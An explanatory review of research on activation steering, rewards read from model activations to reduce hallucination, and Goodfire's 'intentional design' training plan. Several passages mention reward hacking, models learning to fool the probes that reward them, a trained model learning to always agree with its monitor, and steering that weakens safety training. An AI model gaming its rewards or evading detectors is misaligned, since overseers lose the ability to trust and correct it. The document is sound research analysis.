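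Prompting scored 0.89 on average, and three kinds of fine-tuning scored between 0.62 and 0.74. Steering with a difference of means scored 0.24, and steering with features from sparse autoencoders scored 0.17. The best steering method, a new one called ReFT-r1 that learns its vector through training, scored 0.54. Prompting also worked much better on the larger model than on the smaller one, while the difference of means did not. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but if that pattern continues, steering will fall further behind prompting as models improve.

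The same vectors were much better at detecting concepts. When Wu and colleagues used the difference of means to tell texts that contained a concept from texts that didn't, it ranked them correctly 94% of the time, about as often as a prompted language model. Sparse autoencoders were worse at detection too, which the researchers attributed partly to poor labels on many of their features. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) replies that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines at steering.

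Steering works better for personality traits. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that it matched or beat prompting at giving a model such a trait, but did much worse at making it imitate a public figure, which requires knowing facts about that person. The steered text was also less coherent, scoring 49 compared with about 88 for prompting. Steering also fails unpredictably. According to *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), the standard method shifts behaviour in the wrong direction on many inputs. Most users are therefore still better off with a good prompt.

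### Persona vectors

Anthropic's persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy and the tendency to hallucinate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the developer only has to describe the trait in ordinary language, and an automated process then extracts the vector, which is again a difference of means.

A developer can suppress a trait with such a vector by subtracting it while the model runs. Another method, preventative steering, adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Suppose the fine-tuning data contains made-up answers. Training normally changes the weights until the model makes things up too. If adding a hallucination vector already has that effect, the weights don't have to change as much, and much of the tendency should disappear when the developer removes the vector.

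*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of the researchers behind persona vectors recommend preventative steering, which is applied during training, because it preserves accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. When Tang and colleagues audited three models, MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points as they increased the steering strength. However, the method only partly suppressed the traits it targeted. After fine-tuning on data full of each trait, the models showed it 89% to 100% of the time. At the highest steering strength, sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B fell to 28%, but hallucination was still at 95%.

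Steering at run time brought both traits below 6% in all three models. The text stayed coherent except for hallucination in Llama, where coherence fell to 40% at the highest strength. This was an easier task, though, because Tang and colleagues applied run-time steering to the original models, which showed the traits only 4% to 34% of the time. They also didn't measure MMLU for run-time steering, so we can't tell from their audit which method reduces knowledge more. Other work suggests that the loss from run-time steering depends heavily on the details. In tests on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that one run-time method stayed within about 3 points of the original MMLU score, while another lost 16 points when steering towards honesty.

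A model's behaviour can also change greatly while its MMLU score stays stable. When Tang and colleagues used preventative steering against hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one safety test fell from 72% to 4%, probably in part because steering undid damage from the fine-tuning data. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) found that steering can instead weaken a model's safety training while leaving its general abilities intact.

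### Steering a base model to reason

The most striking evidence that steering can raise performance comes from reasoning. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering, checking its steps and going back when something looks wrong. Developers turn a base model into a reasoning model mainly through reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, or through distillation, which trains the model to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning.

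In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the difference between a base model and a reasoning model they could recreate by steering the base model. They first trained small sparse autoencoders on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence, to sort its reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result. They then trained a steering vector for each category in the base model. Finally, they ran the two models together, with the base model writing the answer. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next word, its activations determined which vector to apply.

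Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, solved 61% of the problems in the maths benchmark MATH500, and a version trained with reinforcement learning solved 96%. Steering raised the base model's score to 82%, recovering (82 − 61) / (96 − 61) = 60% of the gap. Across four such pairs of models and three maths benchmarks, steering recovered about 76% of the gap on average. For distilled models the average was much lower, about 11% including a model trained with both distillation and reinforcement learning.

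Steering affected only 5% to 12% of the words or word fragments in the pairs trained with reinforcement learning. When Venhoff and colleagues replaced the vectors with random ones of the same size, the model performed worse than the unsteered base model. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that their vectors may have been worse at capturing what distillation teaches.

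This is good evidence that the base models had many of the necessary skills, but the method doesn't save compute, because the finished reasoning model has to run beside the steered model to determine when to steer it. The experiment also compares the steered model with a base model given the same prompt and a single try, not with the best result other methods could get from the base model.

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, did not use a second model. They trained one steering vector for each layer with reinforcement learning and kept all the original weights fixed. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is 32 × 4,096 trained numbers, or about 131,000, compared with the model's 8 billion weights. The model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 1% to 70%, compared with 76% when they trained all the weights.

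Most of that rise probably doesn't come from better mathematical skill. Sinii and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the model put it in a particular kind of box, which base models rarely do unprompted. Venhoff and colleagues, who had a language model grade the answers, found that the same base model solved 46% of GSM8K problems without steering. The tests differed in other ways too, but a score of 1% almost certainly understates the base model's ability by a wide margin.

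Sinii and colleagues take their results as support for the view that the base model already has reasoning skills. But they assume that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already has, which is much of what they set out to show. A better argument is that they trained only 131,000 values, which seem too few to hold much new mathematics but enough to hold the instruction to work step by step and box the answer.

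### Success within several tries

Another way to find out whether an ability was already there is to let the unsteered model try more than once. If it solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, the probability that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k. Its probability of succeeding at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose steering raises a model's chance of solving a problem on a single try from 30% to 60%. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in ten tries rises only from 97% to 99.99%. How much steering improved the model therefore depends on how many tries it is allowed, because the model could already solve the problem without steering.

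Yue, Chen and colleagues (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2025) used this measure to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on a single try, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries per problem.

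A better model can lose in this way if training concentrates its success on fewer problems. For example, a trained model that always solves 60 problems out of 100 and never solves the other 40 scores 60% however often it tries. A base model that has a 0.2 probability of solving each of 80 problems on each try, and never solves the other 20, scores 16% on one try but about 71% within ten. Yue and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning they studied draws out reasoning that the base model could already produce, while distillation can add new reasoning. This agrees with what Venhoff and colleagues found by steering.

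This measure has two limits. First, a model may guess the right answer after faulty reasoning, and more tries mean more lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K questions it had solved, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them. Second, the result depends on the number of tries allowed. If steering raises p from 0.001 to 0.1, the chance of success within ten tries rises from 1% to 65%, so steering seems to have added an ability. But the unsteered model would succeed 99% of the time if given 5,000 tries, which suggests it already had that ability. Even UNIFORM, the program that picks words at random, would solve every question given enough tries.

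Most importantly, someone has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. A programmer can run ten versions of a program and keep the one that passes the tests, but a patient who gets ten different diagnoses from a chatbot has no similar way to pick out the correct one. Raising p from 0.3 to 0.6 helps the patient but barely changes the ten-try score.

A newer result suggests that steering may sometimes do more than raise the chance of success on the first try. In *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, Le, Hua and Chawla (2026) gave models the first half of the solution to hard training problems as a hint. They trained a steering vector to reproduce the hint's effect, so that the model could later benefit without being given a hint. Success within eight tries rose by 2.6% and 2.2% on average for two small Qwen models. But they trained the weights as well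 as the vector, and eight tries is far fewer than the base models in Yue and colleagues' study needed to catch up.

### Has capability risen?

The evidence on reasoning mostly suggests that steering only elicits skills the model already has, and steering does badly when a task needs facts the model may lack. But steering can still increase capability. If it elicits more than any earlier method, it raises the best performance people can get from the model.

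Others would say that only the performance people can get from a model matters, so steering raises capability whenever it improves that performance. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has remarked that steering can extract more capable behaviour from a model. This view fits how AI helps or harms people. If an attack can be tried only once, a model that succeeds 60% of the time is twice as dangerous as one that succeeds 30%, regardless of what either could do in ten tries. But this view counts too many things as advances, since any improvement over a careless prompt would qualify.

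Steering has seldom beaten the strongest alternatives so far. In AxBench it lost to prompting. Sinii and colleagues also tested LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by training small additions to the weights. Either LoRA or full training did at least as well as the best steering vectors for each of their four models on both maths benchmarks. Steering has therefore done little to raise the best performance developers can get from these models, and it gives most users less than a good prompt would.

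Activation steering could still affect AI development through what researchers learn from it. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that the best interpretability techniques tend to be ones that can directly improve models, and wants the field to produce more such improvements. Venhoff and colleagues hope their findings will help developers build reasoning models more efficiently. *Label-free steering* (2026) already trains steering vectors for reasoning without using correct answers. If reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, developers may find a more efficient way to teach the same thing. That could speed up AI development even if no product ever uses a steering vector.

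## Training a model to hallucinate less with rewards read from its own activations

Developers can also use activations as a training signal. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, used probes to train a model to make up fewer facts. Their method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards, changes the model's weights as RLHF does, but the reward comes from what a network computes as it reads a response rather than from people's opinions of the response.

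The method is meant to make checking a model's factual claims cheaper. A program can check the answer to a maths problem almost for free, so developers can run reinforcement learning on millions of attempts. Checking a claim about an obscure court case takes an expert, or a strong AI model with a search engine, which makes rewarding a model for getting such claims right too expensive for most developers.

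### Four probes

Prasad and colleagues gave about 20,000 questions from the Longfact++ collection to Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google chat model with 12 billion weights. The questions call for long, detailed answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history, and the model's answers averaged about 65 checkable claims each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out the claims and looked them up on the web. Of roughly 5 million claims, it labeled 23% unsupported, which the researchers count as hallucinations, and could not settle another 12%.

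The researchers then trained four probes on Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's verdicts:

- The localization probe finds where each claim begins and ends.
- The classification probe estimates the probability that a claim is false. On claims held back from its training, it ranked a false claim above a true one 94% of the time.
- The correction probe estimates the probability that a correction fixes the error.
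- The retraction probe estimates the probability that a retraction withdraws the right thing.

To get examples for the correction and retraction probes, the researchers told Gemma that a grader had flagged a claim and asked it to maintain, correct or retract the claim. Gemma corrected 48% of the false claims, maintained 40% and retracted 13%. Gemini judged 15% of the corrections successful, compared with 69% of the retractions. This makes sense because a correction requires knowing the right fact, while a retraction only requires admitting doubt.

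### From a flagged claim to a reward

During training, the model writes an answer, and the localization and classification probes flag claims that are at least 70% likely to be false. For each flagged claim, the model writes 32 responses that each maintain, correct or retract it. The correction or retraction probe scores these responses, and reinforcement learning increases the likelihood of those that score above their average.

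The scores work as rewards because the probes are well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match how often things turn out as predicted. If a calibrated probe gives each of 100 corrections an 80% chance of being right, about 80 of them will be. Leaving out some limits on very high and very low scores, the rewards are

correction: p, and retraction: 0.65 · (q − λ),

where p and q are the probabilities of success from the two probes, and λ is an adjustment that starts at 0. Suppose a retraction has a 90% chance of succeeding. It earns 0.65 × 0.9 = 0.585, so attempting a correction pays only if its chance of being right is above 58.5%. The model therefore does best by correcting what it probably knows and retracting the rest. An overconfident correction probe would reward guessing instead. If retractions make up more than 40% of the responses, λ rises and makes them less rewarding,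 so that the model doesn't always take the easier option.

A response must also be readable and specific. The original Gemma grades this in a written judgment, and a response that fails receives no reward or a small penalty.

### Why the probes read a frozen copy

The researchers give the text that the model in training writes to a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The reward probes read the copy's activations, never that model's own.

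If the probes read the activations of the model being trained, training could raise the reward by changing how the model represents a false claim while leaving the claim in the text. The probes instead read a frozen copy, whose activations depend only on the text it is given, so the model can earn a higher reward only by writing something different. The model could still learn to write text that fools the probes, and the researchers make this harder with a drift penalty like the one in RLHF.

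The design seems to have worked in this case. After training, the probes were as good at picking successful corrections and retractions from the trained model's activations as from the frozen copy's, so training had evidently not hidden the information they use. Developers can therefore run the probes on the finished model without keeping a second copy in memory. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* treats a frozen probe as less worrying than one that developers keep retraining, but the general objection to training against a detector still applies to both.

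### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues tested the full system on 999 new questions, and it produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. The improvement came from three sources.

The original model made about 17.5 false claims per answer. The trained model made 15.8 without any help, and this drop accounts for 10 of the 58 percentage points. The drop was a side effect, since the training rewarded only responses to flagged claims, not the answers themselves.

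The next 35 points came from running the probes as a monitor while the model wrote. Whenever they flagged a claim, the model wrote a correction or retraction into the answer and then continued. This reduced the number of false claims to about 9.6, partly because an early mistake no longer led to further ones. The model may also have written more cautiously once its answer contained corrections.

The last 13 points came from the corrections and retractions themselves. They resolved about 3.1 of the remaining false claims but made about 0.9 true ones false, leaving 7.4 false claims per answer.

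The table compares several versions of the system. "In the text" means that corrections and retractions became part of the answer as the model wrote it. Otherwise the system recorded them separately.

| Version | Reduction in hallucinations | Needs the monitor at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 10% | No |
| Original Gemma, corrections in the text | 31% | Yes |
| Trained model, corrections recorded separately | 31% | Yes |
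| Gemma fine-tuned on the labelled examples, corrections in the text | 39% | Yes |
| Trained model, corrections in the text | about 57% | Yes |
| The same, with the best of 32 responses | 58% | Yes |

About five sixths of the improvement therefore disappears if the developer turns the monitor off. But the monitor achieves only 31% with the untrained model, so training and monitoring work much better together than either does alone. Fine-tuning on the labelled examples worked less well than reinforcement learning, and without the monitor it did not reduce hallucinations at all.

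In best-of-32 sampling, the model writes 32 responses to each flagged claim. The method follows the majority on whether to correct or retract the claim, then selects the response of that kind with the highest probe score. Sampling this way added only a point or two.

The 58% somewhat overstates the benefit to readers, because a false claim that the model retracts counts as resolved even though it stays in the text before the retraction. In one answer, the model wrote that the European Commission had blocked a Siemens-Alstom merger in 2005, then wrote that it wasn't aware of a blocked acquisition in that year. Gemini accepted the retraction, but a reader would not learn that the Commission blocked the merger in 2019.

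The monitor also missed 44% of the false claims, and the model mishandled 42% of those the monitor caught. In about 3% of answers, a bad retraction disrupted the rest of the answer. In an answer about the Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model at one point wrote that it had never heard of the case, then kept discussing it and retracting its own statements.

Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so any consistent mistakes it made would affect both. The researchers checked more than 500 of its judgements by hand, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

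### How much cheaper is it?

Computing the probe rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini's web searches would have cost $344,000 for the same number of judgements, or about 90 times as much.

This comparison leaves out the cost of the examples used to train the reward probes. Gemini graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions to produce them. At one search each and the same price, this grading would cost about $23,000 and reduce the saving on a single training run to about 13 times. The saving gets closer to 90 times if the developer reuses the probes for many runs.

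### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

Whether this is safety or capability progress depends partly on which part of truthfulness improved. Truthfulness combines accuracy, calibration and honesty. An accurate model has correct beliefs about the world, a calibrated one expresses the right amount of confidence, and an honest one asserts what it believes, even if the belief is wrong. Some safety researchers count accuracy as a capability goal and the other two as safety goals. *Representation Engineering* (2023) similarly sorts failures of truthfulness into capability failures and dishonesty.

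These properties do not always improve together. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports that larger models are more accurate but not more honest. Calibration is harder to separate from capability, because *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) finds that it tends to improve as models become more capable. Even perfect calibration does not rule out falsehoods. *Truthful AI* (2021) points out that a system could assign 90% probability to nine clearly true statements and one clearly false one and still be perfectly calibrated.

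The case that Gemma became more honest is that its activations contained information about errors that it did not express when asked, and training with the probes brought some of that information into its text. Prasad and colleagues had the original Gemma write 256 responses to each flagged claim, then chose the best one using either the probes' scores or grades that Gemma gave in words. Using the probes' scores gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's own grades made it hallucinate more.

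But the probes learned to predict Gemini's verdicts about the world, not what Gemma believes. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's post about the paper, suggests several reasons why a model might not use what its activations contain. The model may treat the task as closer to writing fiction, or earlier training may have rewarded confident answers over accurate ones. In those cases, getting it to admit doubt makes it more honest. Or the part of the network that checks facts may be poorly connected to the part that writes. It is then less clear that the model had a belief to report, and the training may have repaired a fault in how the model works.

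*The MASK Benchmark* tests honesty more directly. It uses one prompt to elicit a model's belief and another to pressure it to lie, then compares the responses. Prasad and colleagues did not measure honesty this way.

They did not measure the calibration of the model's own statements either, only that of the probes. One result suggests the model's judgement got worse in one respect. The monitor wrongly flagged about one true claim per answer. The original Gemma stood by such claims 29% to 44% of the time, but the trained model almost never did. The reward rules explain this change, because they reward successful corrections and retractions but give nothing for standing by a claim. Since about 85% of flagged claims were false, a model can do well by always agreeing with the monitor. Little good judgement was lost, though, because the original Gemma had also stood by false claims about 40% of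 the time.

### Did Gemma become more accurate?

On ten standard benchmarks, the trained model did about as well as the original. Nine scores changed by 1 percentage point or less, and MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. When Gemini compared pairs of answers from the two models, without the monitor's corrections, it chose the trained model's answer 51% of the time. Most users would probably not notice a difference unless the monitor was on.

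The flat scores are weaker evidence about the model's best performance. In Prasad and colleagues' tests, the original Gemma scored 23% on a maths benchmark on which Google had reported 84%. They suggest that differences in prompts and in how the software extracts answers may explain the gap. A test that understates the model's ability this much could also miss a change in that ability.

The results on long answers hint at better accuracy. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it did not reduce its errors by saying less. It replaced some false claims with claims that Gemini did not reject. The new claims may be facts the model had failed to recall before, or just safer claims.

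Corrections improved more. When the monitor caught a false claim, the original model fixed it 4% of the time with a single response, and the trained model about 17%. Some of these fixes required little knowledge. In one answer, the model cited a 1984 book, *Machine Learning*, by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, then wrote that there was no such book and that Valiant had published his ideas in research papers. Gemini counted this as fixed, although the model did not name the paper it should have cited.

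The original model could achieve most of the trained model's improvement with more tries. When the probes selected the best of 256 responses, it fixed 14% of the false claims that the monitor caught. It could therefore already do much of what training added, which fits the pattern that Yue and colleagues found in reasoning. The trained model fixed 23% with 32 tries, but this doesn't prove that it gained a new ability, because the original may have written good corrections that the probes didn't select.

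It is also unclear whether the method improves Gemma more than older methods could. Prasad and colleagues compared it with fine-tuning and with Gemma's judgements of its own responses, but not with stronger alternatives. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) lists several ways to reduce hallucinations through reinforcement learning without reading activations. One of them, TruthRL, gives different rewards for correct answers, hallucinations and expressions of uncertainty. Finding out whether probes do better would require a comparison on the same model.

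The full system clearly helps users, since an answer with 7 false claims is better than one with 17. But an answer with 7 is still far from one a lawyer could rely on without checking.

### A training signal for tasks that are hard to check

Prasad and colleagues present reducing hallucination as one use of a more general method. They want to use activations to reward models on "open-ended" tasks, where checking an answer is too expensive or impossible. Their stated aim is to "intentionally design models with desirable capabilities". They suggest next using the method to reduce sycophancy and to shorten code and reasoning without making them worse.

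This could raise capabilities because a network may identify a good answer more often than it produces one. The patient described earlier gets ten different diagnoses from a chatbot and cannot tell which is correct. If a probe could pick out the correct one, the chatbot could give only that diagnosis. Reinforcement learning could then make the better diagnoses more common, so that a single try became as good as the best of ten. Because nothing about the procedure is specific to safety, it would also work with labels for promising experiments or sound business plans in place of false claims.

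The method's main limit is that it needs labeled examples. Prasad and colleagues could train their probes because Gemini with a search engine, though expensive to run, could usually tell whether a correction was right. For tasks that no available grader can judge, a developer would have to train a probe on easier cases and hope that it also works on harder ones.

RLHF already gives developers a learned reward for open-ended tasks, so probes have to improve on that. Prasad and colleagues argue that an ordinary reward model, usually a language model, is flexible enough to learn many wrong rules that fit its limited training data. A small probe can learn fewer wrong rules, and it can build on features the model has already learned. *Right Makes Might* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a simple linear probe can predict reward nearly as well as a full reward model. If that holds widely, probes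 may mainly be a way to get a similar reward with less compute.

### Later experiments

No independent group appears to have repeated the hallucination experiment, but several have tried related methods. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) uses a frozen critic that reads a model's internal attention features and adds a penalty for likely hallucinations to the reward. Goodfire has also built probes that detect when a model is cheating to get its reward (*Models know when they're reward hacking*, 2026).

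*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) describes the most closely related method, which aims to make reasoning models stop writing once they have settled on an answer. The researchers trained a probe like Goodfire's to detect this unnecessary reasoning from the activations of a frozen copy of the model, and gave no reward to solutions that contained too much of it. On 500 problems from GSM8K, accuracy rose from 78% to 83%, and the reasoning became 19% shorter. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, accuracy fell from 21% to 18% in the final test, a difference of four problems out of 131, although comparing each model's best score during training had shown a gain. These results are better evidence for the frozen-copy design than for a general gain in capability.

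In *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, Han, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether such rewards improve reasoning. They built a small reward network that reads a model's activations and its attention patterns, which show how much each word draws on earlier ones. They trained this network to give higher scores to solutions that reached the correct answer, then added its score to the usual reward for a correct answer. Across two small Qwen models, several reinforcement learning methods and four maths benchmarks, this raised the share of problems solved within eight tries by an average of 2.88 percentage points.

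This is the best evidence so far that rewards from activations can improve capability, because the gain remains when the model gets several tries. But the gain is small. With one standard training method, the smaller model's average rose by 3.35 points, and half of that came from solving two more of the 30 problems in the AIME 2025 maths competition. Eight tries are also too few to show that the ability was new. And because a program can check maths answers, the experiment is weak evidence about tasks that are hard to check.

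A feature can be related to success without being a good thing to maximise. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports an experiment that used sparse autoencoder features to choose between a robot's possible actions. The chosen actions scored much higher on those features, but the robot did not succeed more often.

### Experiments that could show a gain in capability

A test with short factual questions would distinguish greater accuracy from greater caution when a model hallucinates less. Researchers could count correct answers, wrong answers and admissions of ignorance, as with the chatbot and its 100 exam questions. If correct answers rose, they would need to check whether the original model could match the gain with a better prompt, or by generating many answers and using a probe to choose among them.

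Testing the larger claim requires a task whose answers are expensive but possible to check, such as finding errors in research papers. Researchers could train several copies of a model on this task, each with the same total budget, including labels. One copy would learn from probes, another from a language model's written judgements, and another from a smaller number of expert judgements. A fourth would learn from a probe trained on scrambled labels, to reveal any improvement unrelated to the activations. Experts would then grade all the copies on new papers, along with the original model, which would get the best available prompts and hundreds of tries.

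If the copy trained with probes found errors that the original almost never found in hundreds of tries, the method would probably have added a new ability. If the copy found only errors that the original also found eventually, the method could still speed up AI development, provided the probes beat the other rewards at the same cost. It would do so by letting developers use reinforcement learning on many tasks that are now too expensive to check.

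## Goodfire's plan to control what a model learns during training

Prasad and colleagues rewarded Gemma for good corrections, but the reward could not control what else Gemma learned. Goodfire hopes to control that too. In February 2026, its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, set out a plan he calls *intentional design* in the company's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers would use interpretability tools to see what a model is about to learn from each training example, and let it learn only the parts they want.

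At present, developers train a model, test it, adjust the training data and try again. McGrath describes this as open-loop control, engineers' term for a system that acts without checking its effects as it goes, such as a heater on a timer. He wants training to work more like a heater with a thermostat, using interpretability to measure what the model is learning.

### Taking an update apart

Training consists of many small corrections to a model's weights. After each batch of examples, a procedure called backpropagation calculates how the model's error would change if each weight were slightly different. The training process uses the resulting list of numbers, called the *gradient*, to shift every weight in the direction that reduces the error. The gradient covers billions of weights, so a developer can't tell by looking at it what the model is learning.

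McGrath's example is a text that does basic arithmetic in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic, but it also learns to talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire runs a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations, which shows how active each feature is at every word. Backpropagation also shows which change in the activations would reduce the error fastest. Goodfire then scores each feature by how closely that change matches the feature's direction:

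score of feature i = average over all words of aᵢ · (dᵢ · g),

where aᵢ is how active the feature is at a word, dᵢ is its direction, and g is the change in the activations at that word that would reduce the error fastest (the gradient with its sign reversed). To calculate the inner product dᵢ · g, one multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. A positive score suggests that training on the text will strengthen the feature.

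Suppose the activations are two numbers and g at some word is (2, 1). An arithmetic feature with direction (1, 0) and activity 3 scores 3 × (1 × 2 + 0 × 1) = 6. A pirate feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and activity 2 scores 2 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 4. Training on the text would strengthen both features considerably. In Goodfire's real example, training also strengthened features for encouraging language and for transitional phrases that begin with "So", which have little to do with arithmetic.

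McGrath calls this way of reading gradients "somewhat hacky". The formula gives a feature that is inactive throughout the text a score of 0, however strongly training pushes the model towards it. The method could therefore miss a trait that a text encourages without displaying. One of McGrath's reasons for wanting such a method is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly in many other situations. If the features behind the wider misbehaviour are inactive in the narrow data, these scores will not reveal them.

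### Why deleting the pirate fails

The developer could then remove the pirate part of the update by subtracting the part of g that lies along the pirate direction. In the example, this leaves (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The result has an inner product of 0 with the pirate feature, so the update no longer seems to teach pirate speech.

In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath said that this "works very poorly". A model that talks like a pirate still predicts the training text better, and parts throughout the network can support pirate speech. If the developer blocks this learning halfway through the network, it happens in a later layer instead. Because these two features overlap, deletion also cuts the arithmetic feature's inner product with the update from 2 to 0.8, so the model would learn less arithmetic too.

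McGrath prefers methods that reduce how much training pushes the model towards the unwanted trait, an approach he calls not fighting backprop. One of these is inoculation prompting. If a developer tells a model not to cheat on its training tasks but training rewards it for cheating anyway, the model learns to ignore instructions. The same reward teaches it much less if the developer has said that cheating is fine. For the pirate text, a developer could ask for pirate speech in the prompt during training. The prompt would already make the accent likely, so the model would mostly learn the arithmetic, and it should speak normally once the prompt is gone. Preventative steering with persona vectors uses a similar idea.

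But inoculation prompting is still open-loop, because the developer uses the same prompt whether or not an example involves cheating. McGrath wants to make a separate choice for each example. Nobody could review millions of updates by hand, so he imagines a language model doing it, guided by written principles.

### What Goodfire has demonstrated

McGrath writes that existing algorithms can keep the arithmetic and leave out the pirate speech, but his essay neither describes them nor reports their results. He also concedes that a developer could solve the pirate problem in other ways, such as by generating maths solutions in ordinary English. He expects intentional design to have an advantage because it would need no extra data and could deal with each example during training. To show this, researchers would have to compare it with those simpler methods on a problem that is hard to solve with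 them.

The main result the essay cites is the hallucination work by Prasad and colleagues, who used probes to reward whole responses and did not choose which parts of an update to keep. Their experiment supports the general idea that interpretability can guide training, but it is not evidence that developers can choose which individual lessons a model learns.

Several other parts of the plan depend on better interpretability tools. A feature's meaning can change as a model learns, which would make its label out of date. Sparse autoencoders also tend to split connected concepts into fragments. As an example, McGrath said in the interview that it does little good to adjust how a model treats Mondays and then wait for Tuesday to come up in the training data. Long responses are another problem, because they contain too much to interpret and a model can write them in an enormous number of ways.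 According to The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath and Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, accept that developers probably shouldn't use these techniques on the most advanced models yet.

Goodfire has since made progress on predicting what training data will teach. Ai2 (2026), a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models and their training data, describes Goodfire's study of its model Olmo 3. Training on pairs of better and worse answers had improved Olmo's general abilities but also made it more willing to help with harmful requests presented as fiction or hypothetical questions. Goodfire traced part of this change to individual pairs in which the preferred answer encouraged compliance. It then tested changes meant to fix the problem while preserving the improvements in general abilities.

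The method can also find changes that an evaluator with a list of known dangers would never have tested for. For example, it revealed that the training made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish.

The Olmo project is a clear case of safety research that also helps with capabilities. Without it, a developer might have to choose between a more capable model and one that refuses more harmful requests. Fixing the harmful behaviour while keeping the gains reduces the alignment tax, which is what a developer gives up to make a model safer. It also makes the more capable model easier to release.

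### Safer models from fewer examples

McGrath expects intentional design to help with alignment by letting developers see and remove unintended lessons before the model absorbs them. He expects the same method to let models learn from ordinary written feedback, using fewer examples.

A rater who picks the better of two answers gives at most one bit of information, however long the answers are. The rater might know that the arithmetic was right and only the pirate voice was annoying, but most training methods don't use this knowledge. With intentional design, the rater could write "stop talking like a pirate". Because features have labels in plain language, a language model could find the ones that match this comment and change what the model being trained learns about them. The correction would apply directly to the relevant parts of the network, whereas an ordinary reward would spread it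 across everything that was active.

McGrath also expects a "dramatically better return to scale", meaning that each increase in computing power would improve the model more. His essay gives no measurements for this or for the savings in data. Reading features and consulting a language model about each example would also take computing power, and he accepts that any tool used in training has to bring enough benefit to justify the resources it uses.

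If these predictions came true, intentional design would advance capabilities more directly than RLHF or activation steering. Those methods mostly helped people draw out abilities a model already had. A developer who could get the same learning from half the data and computing power could spend the savings on a stronger model. The method would therefore raise the best performance a given budget can buy and speed up AI development.

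At first, though, the effect might be closer to elicitation. McGrath expects most of the early benefit to come in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, because the model has already formed most of its concepts by then. He compares the work to carving a statue from a block of marble. Choosing among existing concepts may change the model's habits more than it adds to its abilities.

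The safety and performance benefits are hard to separate because they come from the same operation, applied to different features. A developer who can stop a model from learning to flatter users can also stop it from learning a useless habit of starting sentences with "So", and use the training to teach it mathematics instead.

### Silico and its customers

In February 2026, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced $150 million of new funding at a valuation of $1.25 billion. It named intentional design as the first pillar of the company's work and scientific discovery as the second. Scientific discovery means studying specialised models to find out what they have learned about subjects such as biology.

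The company sells Silico, a platform where customers can inspect, debug and train their own models. According to *the most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review of research on training with model internals, Goodfire opened a private test version in July 2026 and showed that it could reproduce the hallucination method.

Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*, the product page for Silico, advertises health checks and debugging alongside learning from less data, and states that "the same internals that make a model interpretable make it more capable". The company's home page, *Understand and debug your AI model*, also offers both to find undesired behaviour and to improve performance. Goodfire reports that feedback from a model's internals helped one model propose about 30% more viable candidate materials with the desired properties, a performance gain with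 no obvious connection to safety.

Goodfire has been open about wanting interpretability to make AI both safer and more capable. Its chief executive, Eric Ho, wrote in an earlier essay, *On Optimism for Interpretability*, that the work "isn't just about making AI safer" and should also unlock AI's full potential.

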